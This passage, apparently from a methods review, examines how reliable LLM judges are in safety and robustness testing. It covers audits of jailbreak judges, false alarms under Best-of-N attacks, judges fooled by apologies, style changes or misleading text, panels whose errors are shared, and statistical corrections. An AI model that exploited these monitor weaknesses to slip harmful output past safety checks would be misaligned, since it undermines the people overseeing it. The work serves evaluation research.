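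In a small audit in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), agreement with the judge depended heavily on which outputs were sampled. One annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 93 of 100 randomly drawn outputs, including all 14 that the judge had called harmful. Agreement fell to 15 of 25 on outputs drawn from categories that were harder to label. The audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included extra outputs on which judges disagreed. GPT-4o was right on 103 of the 132 outputs with a clear human label, and Llama Guard on 102. Another 108 outputs were too ambiguous or partial to count either way.

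A shortage of easy refusals among the selected outputs can't fully explain the audit's near-chance accuracy, because StrongREJECT's instructions did well on Mu's harder set, where 22% of the outputs were also harmful and none were refusals. More likely causes are that the judges shared StrongREJECT's mistakes and that the attacks and smaller target models produced unusual text. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the low accuracy if the 95% agreement is typical.

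The audit seems to justify a narrower conclusion, that once StrongREJECT had flagged an output in these tests, the other four judges gave little indication of whether the flag was right. This matters a lot for an attack success rate, which is a count of flags. But the audit can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed. It also doesn't cover current frontier models. All four judges date from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers left out proprietary models partly because sending them harmful material often led to account suspensions.

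### When the judges agreed and were wrong

The researchers also asked whether a tester could trust a verdict on which several judges agreed. If p is the share of judges that call an output harmful, their "Judge Concordance score" is

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

taking 0 log₂ 0 as zero. Four judges who all agree score 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19, and an even split scores 0. On several of the 100 requests the judges were nearly unanimous, yet their verdicts consistently differed from the human labels. Adding judges therefore offers little protection when they share errors, as the next section explains.

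*A Coin Flip for Safety* released two datasets based on these results. One of them, ReliableBench, contains the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. Some of this improvement probably arises because the same verdicts were used to choose the requests and to measure accuracy on them, and new judges may be more accurate on other requests. A benchmark of requests that are easy to judge may also leave out subtle harms that matter more.

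JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right. To check that these outputs were hard for judges in general, the researchers left out each judge in turn and selected outputs that the other three all misjudged. The remaining judge's accuracy fell well below its overall level, in one case to 17%. The dataset could help developers find weaknesses in a new judge, but a low score on it is weak evidence of poor accuracy in ordinary use, since it consists almost entirely of other judges' mistakes.

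### How false alarms accumulate

Attack success rates are especially vulnerable to false alarms when a tester tries each request many times and counts it as a success if the judge flags any output. If the judge raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless outputs, and these errors are independent, the probability of at least one in K harmless outputs is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ.

| False alarms per output | Chance of at least one in 50 outputs | Chance of at least one in 10,000 outputs |
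|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 9.5% |

The Best-of-N condition made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in a thousand would produce about ten false alarms in that many attempts, so nearly every request would count as a success even if the chatbot never said anything harmful. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% per request, the judge could wrongly flag at most about one in 195,000 harmless outputs. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing the judge on roughly 585,000 harmless outputs without a single false alarm.

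Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If all of a judge's false alarms fall on a tenth of the requests, at most a tenth of the requests can count as false successes, no matter how many attempts there are.

More attempts also find more real failures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. A Qwen3 judge with StrongREJECT's instructions counted 50% of the requests as successes, compared with none when the model answered once. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%, so most of the increase was probably real. A simple program that searched for refusal phrases counted 100%, partly because it treated incoherent text as a success.

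The same arithmetic applies to ordinary robustness tests. Suppose a tester sends the shop chatbot 50 misspelt versions of each question and fails the question if the judge rejects any of the answers. With a false alarm rate of 1%, about 40% of the questions would fail even if every answer were acceptable. The tester can avoid this by counting failures per answer, or by having a person check at least one flagged answer before failing the question.

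### What multiplying by precision corrects

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In the paper's main example, this moves Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

If there is only one output per request, the calculation correctly removes false alarms. When a judge flags 80 of 100 outputs and 22% of its flags are right, about 18 of the flagged outputs are harmful. But the calculation doesn't count harmful outputs that the judge passed, so the result is too low if there are any.

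The same calculation can undercount real successes when the judge flags several outputs per request. Suppose it flags five outputs for each of those 80 requests. If its flags are right independently of one another, the probability that at least one of the five is right is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%, so about 57 of the requests are real successes instead of 18. If the five flags for a request are always all right or all wrong, the number is still 18. The true number probably lies in between, and only human labels on several outputs per request can narrow it down.

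The researchers allow for this elsewhere in the paper by calculating the chance of at least one harmful output for different numbers of flags. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is actually harmful, though someone still has to read them to confirm it.

Precision also can't be carried over from one test to another, because it depends on the share of outputs that are harmful. The invented judge above has a precision of 22% when 3% of outputs are harmful, but with the same error rates it would have a precision of 79% if 30% were harmful. A tester who compares attacks or chatbots must therefore estimate precision separately for each, or use one of the corrections based on both error rates that a later section covers.

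### Tone and style

A judge's accuracy can fall when the outputs it has to judge look different from its validation data. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who labelled the rewritten outputs gave almost exactly the same verdicts as before. Several judges did not, especially on the stories:

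| Judge | Missed failures, original | Missed failures, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 outputs, so the smaller changes may be noise. The HarmBench judge's increase, 12 outputs out of 50, is harder to dismiss as noise. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's overall accuracy. Llama Guard 3 judged 92% of the original outputs correctly, although it did badly in the "Coin Flip" audit. Eiras and colleagues also showed that text designed to mislead a judge can make it miss far more failures than a change of style can.

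Tone had an even larger effect in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), *Safer or Luckier?*. They gave 11 judges pairs of outputs that were identical except that one began with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. Both outputs contained the same harmful text, so they were equally unsafe and the right verdict was a tie.

GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with an apology by 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83. Command R, a model from Cohere, favoured the version without the apology by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus showed almost no preference. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so most judges probably learned to associate an apology with safety.

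The effect was smaller when the two outputs came from different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's outputs changed its win rate by at most 15 points. But the two outputs compared in a robustness test can be very similar, so the larger figures may be more relevant there. If typing errors make a chatbot apologise before giving the same harmful answer, a pairwise judge could rate the new output as safer.

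Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement were not necessarily less sensitive to tone. If most safe outputs in the validation data contain an apology, a judge can score well by recognising apologies. A tester can detect this by adding and removing apologies in human-labelled outputs. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* automates such tests. In preliminary experiments with four judges, changes in formatting, wording or length could cause errors, and no judge was reliable in every setting.

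### Audits of newer judges

Recent audits mostly report higher judge accuracy than the "Coin Flip" study did, although none repeats its design. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator on whether outputs were unsafe. The annotator labelled 185 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and unsafe outputs were overrepresented in the sample. The study tested different wordings of harmful requests, so it is one of the closer matches to a robustness test.

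In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched human reviewers' safety verdicts on 269 of 300 everyday conversations (89.7%). The reviewers also inspected each disagreement, which may have raised the figure if they changed any of their own verdicts. These conversations weren't adversarial, and the reported figures don't separate false alarms from missed failures.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared the combined verdicts of three judges with human verdicts on 600 outputs. The judges agreed with people on 89.0% of the outputs and raised few false alarms, but they missed 23.6% of the attacks that people considered successful. FAR.AI calls an attack "universal" if its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one area of misuse. If the judges miss the same share of successes everywhere, and nobody corrects for it,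 an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to pass that threshold. The leaderboard could therefore understate how many universal attacks exist.

A small judge can miss nearly every failure and still agree with a reference judge on most outputs. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same 900 outputs from Gemma 3 12B as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B never used the "compliance" label, but it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of outputs because most were refusals. Of the 128 outputs Gemini labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal. Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 outputs as compliance.

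Gemini may also have missed many compliant outputs. In a human-labelled sample, weighted to represent all 900 outputs, people found compliance in 28.2% and Gemini in 14.9%. Because the sample was small, the human figure could be off by about 15 percentage points either way. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed Llama's problem immediately.

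An audit also applies only to the prompt that the judge received, so a tester who later changes the prompt needs to repeat the audit. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, it called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's outputs harmful. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or framing changed this share by up to 20.1 percentage points. Verdicts about copyright varied most, and those about harassment did not vary at all. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was best.

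A judge may not apply a clear definition of safety in the prompt if it differs from the judge's default standard. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could use new information but rarely changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with their defaults. Judges also seem to be better at assessing obvious harms than specialised ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them less consistent on financial advice than on violence, though it too had no human labels. A bank that tests a chatbot against its own rules should therefore have people label the chatbot's outputs, including some that break those rules without sounding dangerous.

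## The regress: checking a judge that is itself an unverified network

Testers use an LLM judge to find out whether a chatbot is robust, but the judge is also a language model, and usually nobody knows whether it is robust either. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a preprint in which MIT researchers claimed that GPT-4 could ace the university's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics debunked the claim within hours, pointing out that the researchers had relied on GPT-4 to grade itself. A second judge would not obviously have helped, because someone would have had to check that judge too.

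### The argument in steps

The worry can be written as an argument with four steps:

1. A robustness verdict is only as good as the test oracle that gives it.
2. For free text, the oracle is an LLM judge, a neural network whose own robustness nobody has proven.
3. To trust the judge, the tester must test it, and this requires a second oracle that can tell whether the judge's verdicts are right.
4. The second oracle is also an unproven neural network, so it needs a third, and so on.

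If all four steps hold, no robustness verdict on a text generator has a foundation. There are four common replies, and each denies something different:

| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Check the judge against human labels | That the second oracle has to be a neural network (step 4) |
| Check whether the judge is consistent | That testing the judge requires a second oracle (step 3) |
| Use a panel of judges | That the tester has to trust any single judge (step 3) |
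| Replace the judge with code | That the oracle has to be a neural network at all (step 2) |

Robustness tests are especially prone to this problem because the judge also reads the misspelt question. If "reciept" leads the chatbot to misread the question, a similar judge may misread it the same way and pass the bad answer.

### Stopping at human labels

The regress ends if people check the judge against reference labels they supply. The labels show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, which is all a tester needs to estimate a failure rate, though they don't prove anything about the judge's inner workings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes this approach and includes the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate. According to the paper, most existing evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes such as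 combining several prompts.

Even a proof that a judge is robust would not show that its verdicts are reliable. A judge that passes every answer is perfectly robust, because its verdict never changes, but it never catches a bad answer.

Judges are also easier to check than chatbots. A chatbot can word an acceptable answer in countless ways, but a judge picks from a few labels. Once a person has labelled an answer, a computer can compare that label with the judge's without error, so the comparison doesn't require a second judge.

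However, the tester knows the error rate only from a sample. Shankar and colleagues point out that fully aligning a judge with a person would require the person to label every output, which would defeat the purpose of having a judge. There are also three objections to ending the regress at human labels.

Human experts can also disagree about whether an answer is correct. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) hired finance professionals to write 160 questions with unambiguous answers and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and three experts judged each of the 1,200 answers. Although the experts had a correct solution in front of them, all three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. The researchers excluded 14% as ambiguous because the experts reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure.

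When experts disagree on some items, the judge's error rate can only be given as a range. Suppose a judge matches the experts on 90% of the clear items, and the clear items are 86% of the total. Its accuracy over all items is then between 77% and 91%, depending on how the tester settles the other 14%. The tester can settle those items openly by using the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues propose. But a range this wide could leave it unclear whether a chatbot close to the pass threshold passes.

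Labels can also be consistently wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human verdicts inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those verdicts. If similar people supply the reference labels, an error they share with the judge counts as agreement.

**Criteria shift while people grade.** Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners tried it, mostly on a prompt for extracting names from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most items were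 proper nouns. One of these two also gave a bad grade twice to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading outputs. The study was small, and people who grade against a written refund policy should have less room to drift than people who decide for themselves what a good extraction is. Still, the early and late labels in a sample may reflect different criteria. A tester can reduce the problem by having people grade a first batch, write down the criteria they ended up with, and then use them to grade the whole sample, including the first batch. A new version of the chatbot can make the old labels out of date, because new types of output may change the criteria again.

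The results in *No Free Labels* suggest that we can't rely on a capable judge model to grade outputs that are too hard for human graders, even though checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. GPT-4o's kappa in pairwise judging fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answers to questions it had got wrong.

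Giving the judge a reference answer written by an expert largely solved the problem. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with one than GPT-4o could without. But the reference has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with one that people had deliberately made wrong. References can easily be wrong by accident, too. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

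These judges are all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can answer more questions. But the important comparison is between the judge and the chatbot it tests, and chatbots have improved too. If both misunderstand the same accounting rule, the judge will pass the chatbot's wrong answers.

Experts took about an hour to write and verify each finance question and its reference answer, or roughly 160 hours in all. A robustness test can reuse this work, because one reference answer applies to every misspelt version of a question, as long as the meaning has not changed. For the shop chatbot, the refund policy serves as the reference, and the judge needs no other information about refunds.

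### Whether consistency can replace labels

A tester who can't get labels might instead use metamorphic testing on the judge, as with a classifier. The tester swaps the two answers, rewords the prompt or repeats the question, and checks whether the verdict stays the same. This needs no second oracle because a computer can compare the verdicts.

Consistency tests can show that a judge is bad without using any labels. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same two responses when their order is swapped, at least one verdict is wrong, so its error rate over both orders is at least half its flip rate. Norman and colleagues measured a flip rate of 36.7% for Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, so at least 18% of its verdicts were wrong.

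A low flip rate can't show that a judge is good. Claude Opus 4.6 had a flip rate of 2.2% on the same benchmark, so at least 1.1% of its verdicts were wrong, but the flip rate puts no upper limit on its errors. The same audit found judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased.

Rewording an answer can make it less acceptable, in which case the judge should change its verdict. Someone therefore has to decide whether the verdict should have changed. Swapping and repeating avoid this difficulty because they leave the answers unchanged.

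Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested whether judges that repeat a verdict also repeat their reason for it. Four models wrote 320 texts for two simulated human resources tools, one for performance reviews and one for career statements. The same four models then judged every text 90 times against a list of yes-or-no criteria, at a setting meant to minimise randomness. To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or claim from each explanation, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the share of runs in the largest group.

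| What the judge had to check | Runs that gave the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement is within its word limit | 30% |
| Career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| Headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Review mentions at least two project examples | 96% |

The verdicts themselves repeated more than 99% of the time. On the word limit, for instance, a judge's output might give a count of 185 words in one run and 192 in another, with a verdict of "yes" both times. Shergadwala calls this a stability trap, because an auditor who looked only at the verdicts would think the judge was reliable.

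The unstable reasons matter less in some cases than in others. If a review really has 190 words, both counts lead to the correct verdict, and a miscount matters only near the limit. For "action-oriented", one run might cite the word "transform" and another "lead", and both could be good evidence. Shergadwala did not measure accuracy, so the study doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong, but it does show that a tester can't infer from a stable verdict that the judge has a stable basis for it.

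### Why a panel does not escape the problem

Voting can produce a reliable verdict from unreliable judges if their errors are independent. If three judges with independent errors are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

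Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 10% of items, perhaps because they misread a clause in the policy. Suppose also that their remaining errors are independent.

| Judges on the panel | Independent errors | All wrong on the same 10% | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
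| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 80.0% |

In the middle column, no number of judges can raise accuracy above 90%. The shared errors also make agreement misleading. With independent errors, three judges who agree are wrong only 1.5% of the time. With the shared errors, they agree on 733 of 1,000 items and are wrong on 101 of those, or 14%. If a tester sends only the 267 split votes to a person, that person will see none of the 101 mistakes. Judges do agree on wrong verdicts in practice, as the nearly unanimous safety judges in the "Coin Flip" audit did.

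Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often give the same answer just because both are right, so the measure corrects for accuracy in the same way that kappa corrects for chance:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. c_exp is how often they would agree if they kept their accuracy but erred independently. If two models are each right on 80% of questions with ten options, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 9, or 64.4%. If they actually give the same answer 75% of the time, κₚ is about 0.30.

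Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. This could partly be because the similar models were more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

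Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions seemed to explain little of this. The researchers warn that the trend could weaken panels of judges, because the judges would be less independent than they appear.

This evidence is limited because the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions and the study shows a correlation without establishing its cause. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to assume that judges from three companies make independent errors.

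A panel can also share a bias that people lack. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 language models to describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. 151 people and a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated what the models actually wrote. No judge rated models from its own company. On "responsiveness", roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with a user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap.

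This might mean that judges share a concept of a helpful assistant that people don't have. However, Contreras calls the pattern only suggestive. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) before correcting for the number of traits tested, and it is based on 25 models.

Noise in the human ratings may explain most of the study's other striking gap. The panel's ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, while the human ratings correlated at 0.44. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and noise weakens a rating's correlation with any other measure. The standard correction divides 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, which gives about 0.79.

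Panels are still useful against random errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge did. But to know whether a particular panel has this advantage, the tester has to measure how often its members are wrong together, which requires reference labels. Even κₚ requires the correct answers, because they determine each model's accuracy.

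### What screening without labels can do

DeShong and colleagues combined several label-free checks into a procedure for choosing a judge. They were building a chatbot to coach students of dental hygiene, and experts had too little time to grade everything. Their procedure has six stages:

1. Decide what to measure, and give anything with a definite right answer to code.
2. Look for missing, impossible or constant scores.
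3. Compare each candidate judge with two commercial judges, to see whether it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.
4. Test whether judges favour their own model family or the model that wrote the training data.
5. Check whether the choice of chatbot depends on the choice of judge.
6. Have experts grade answers without seeing the judges' scores, and keep a judge that agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

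The checks caught some problems. One chatbot's answers were cut off partway, which had lowered its scores. One commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge reported. Two of the three candidate judges passed the stage 3 comparison on six of seven measures.

But DeShong and colleagues did not carry out stage 6, so nobody knows whether the judges that passed were accurate. They say that the first five stages narrow down the candidates without validating them. For example, the one judge that reported the invented facts would have been right if all the others had missed them, but comparing it with the majority would still have counted against it.

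The stage 3 rule is also easier to pass with less data. A judge passes if the confidence interval for its difference from the commercial judges includes zero, and a smaller sample makes the interval wider. DeShong and colleagues note that failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the judges are equivalent.

Screening of this kind can save expert time by ruling out judges that are inconsistent, broken or obviously biased before anyone grades an answer, but it can't supply the error rates that the tester needs. The next section covers how many labels a judge can save once the experts have started grading.

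### Replacing the judge with code

A short program can check some properties without a judge, such as whether an answer has at most 200 words, contains a required sentence or links only to approved pages. The program gives the same result every time, and a person can read its code. Shergadwala recommends using code for everything it can check and keeping LLM judges for tone, meaning and reading comprehension.

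A check written in code breaks the regress where one can be used, because the oracle is no longer a neural network. Participants in the EvalGen study seemed to treat code differently for this reason. Several wanted to read the programs and choose between them, and one said that programs of ten lines or fewer were short enough to read. They found checks by a language model harder to trust, partly because they were harder to edit.

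Code can still check the wrong thing. All the participants in that study had a criterion against hashtags in the output, and two of them got the same program, which searched for the hashtag character. One wanted the program to accept "Nike" in the output when a tweet contained "#Nike", and it did. The other wanted the name excluded too, so the program was wrong for that user however reliably it ran.

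For the shop chatbot, a search for "30 days" would pass "We do not give refunds within 30 days" and fail "You have a month". The shop could avoid some of these errors by making the chatbot fill in a form with each reply, with fields for the decision, the deadline and the accepted proof of purchase. A program could then compare the fields with the policy. Someone would still have to check that the reply matches the form, but that is easier than judging whether the reply is acceptable.

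Using code for part of the test gives the judge fewer chances to be wrong. In the first shop example, the judge raised 57 false alarms on 950 sound pairs, a rate of 6%. If code could correctly settle 570 of those pairs, the judge would raise about 23 false alarms on the other 380 at the same rate. The reduction would be smaller if, as seems likely, judges are wrong more often on the pairs that code can't settle. The error rate on those pairs needs to be measured separately.

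The judge still has to make the decisions it was introduced for: whether a freely worded answer is correct, whether it settles the customer's question, and whether an omission matters.

### A chain of calibrations, and where it ends

Measurement science deals with a similar regress. A laboratory can't prove that its balance is right, so it calibrates the balance with reference weights that another laboratory has compared with a national standard. Each comparison adds some uncertainty to the final result. The chain ends in an agreed definition, which for the kilogram has been based on a fixed value of the Planck constant since 2019.

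A judge can have a chain of the same kind. The tester compares the judge with human labels, and compares the labels with the decisions of whoever is responsible for the requirement, such as the shop's refund team. If the judge matches the labels on 93% of pairs and the labels match the team's decisions on 95%, the judge matches the team on between 88% and 98% of pairs. The lower figure applies when the two sets of disagreements fall on entirely different pairs. This statement has the same form as a calibration certificate for a balance, but it is much weaker.

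A balance that is accurate at 100 grams and at 200 grams is very likely accurate at 150, but a judge's accuracy on some texts doesn't ensure its accuracy on others. The HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful outputs after a change of style. The unit of weight also stays fixed, whereas the practitioners in the EvalGen study kept revising their criteria as they read more outputs. A judge's calibration therefore holds only for outputs like the labelled ones, the prompt the judge received, and the criteria the labellers used.

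So the argument fails in its general form, because it wrongly assumes that trust requires a proof and that only another neural network can check a judge. But a narrower version holds, which is that a chain of checks containing only language models can't establish how often the final verdict is wrong, no matter how many judges agree or how consistent they are. Adding human labels fixes this only for answers that the labellers are competent to assess. When a chatbot answers questions that no available expert can settle and no program can check, the tester can't measure the judge's errors, so the real failure rate may differ from the reported one by an unknown amount.

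## Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

A tester can use human labels to measure how often a judge misses failures and how often it raises false alarms, then use those two error rates to estimate the real failure rate from the rate based on the judge's verdicts. The calculation is short, but the estimate is often too uncertain to tell whether a chatbot passes. Sometimes the tester would do better to use the human labels alone.

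### The correction formula

A judge flags the real failures that it catches and the sound pairs on which it raises false alarms. If TPR is its true positive rate, TNR its true negative rate and F the real failure rate, it should report a failure rate of about

F_judge = F × TPR + (1 − F) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for F gives the correction:

F = (F_judge + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

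Suppose a judge flags 160 of 2,000 test pairs, or 8%, and has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.95. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. At that rate, 80 of the 2,000 pairs are real failures, and the judge would flag 64 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 1,920 sound pairs, which is 96, for a total of the 160 flags observed.

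This judge's false alarms and missed failures cancel out when 20% of pairs are real failures. The raw failure rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound pairs as often as real failures. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero, so no correction is possible. The formula can also give a negative rate. If the judge in the example had flagged only 4% of pairs, fewer than its false alarms alone should produce, the estimate would be −1.3%, which a tester would report as zero.

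### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The tester knows TPR and TNR only from samples, and the errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If the judge assessed n test pairs, and people labelled m₁ real failures and m₀ sound pairs to measure its error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[F_judge(1 − F_judge)/n + (1 − F)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + F² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

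The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Here is the result for the example, first with 200 labelled pairs of each kind and then with 2,000 labelled sound pairs:

| | 200 failures, 200 sound pairs | 200 failures, 2,000 sound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the 2,000 judged pairs | 14% | 61% |
| Variance from the true negative rate | 85% | 37% |
| Variance from the true positive rate | 0.5% | 2% |
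| 95% interval for the failure rate | −0.2% to 8.2% | 2.0% to 6.0% |

If the pass threshold is 5%, neither interval shows whether the chatbot passes.

The true negative rate matters most at first because it applies to 96% of the pairs. An error of one percentage point in the tester's figure for it moves the estimated failure rate by about 1.3 points, while the same error in the true positive rate moves it by about 0.05 points.

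Measuring the true positive rate takes a lot of labeling when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 4%, people would have to label about 5,000 randomly chosen pairs to find 200 real failures. Reading only the flagged pairs would be faster, but it would leave out the failures that the judge missed. Adding artificial failures also takes less labeling, though a judge may catch those more easily than natural ones.

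A tester can use fewer labelled failures. With 20 instead of 200, and 2,000 labelled sound pairs, the interval widens only from 2.0–6.0% to 1.8–6.2%. But the true positive rate still matters when the estimate is close to the threshold. If the judge catches 16 of 20 failures, its true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Across that range, with everything else fixed, the estimated failure rate falls from 5.6% to 3.5%.

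Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample, perhaps ten pairs of each kind, to decide how to divide the rest of the labels. Under their rule, a tester with 400 labels for the judge in the example would use about 340 on sound pairs and 60 on failures. This would narrow the interval from about ±4.2 points to ±3.4.

They also recommend adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the judge's error counts, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples. For the example, the adjusted interval runs from 0% to 7.8% with 200 labelled sound pairs, and from 2.0% to 6.1% with 2,000.

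In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw figure almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. Lee and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often six chatbots won human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. The corrected intervals contained the human figure in 95% to 99% of runs, but they averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for a threshold of 5%.

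### Testing against a threshold

A tester may only need to know whether the failure rate is below the threshold, α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a hypothesis test. The test starts from the assumption that the chatbot's real failure rate is at least α, and the chatbot passes only if the judge's results would be unlikely under that assumption.

The first step is to translate the threshold into the rate at which the judge would flag pairs from a chatbot exactly on the borderline:

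α′ = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × α.

For a 5% threshold and the judge above, α′ is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 8.75%. The second step is to subtract a margin for sampling error in the judged pairs and in the two error rates. A margin of 1.645 standard errors keeps the risk of passing a borderline chatbot at 5%. With 200 labelled pairs of each kind, this margin is 2.6 percentage points, so the chatbot passes only if the judge flags fewer than 6.1% of its pairs. That corresponds to an estimated failure rate of about 1.5%, less than a third of the 5% threshold.

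The chatbot in the example, with 8% of its pairs flagged, does not pass. With 2,000 labelled sound pairs, the limit on the flagged rate rises to 7.4%. Even if the tester knew both error rates exactly, the limit would be 7.7%, so 2,000 judged pairs are too few for the chatbot to pass at 8%. The pass rule in a draft standard such as ISO's compares the measured rate with the threshold and makes no allowance for this uncertainty.

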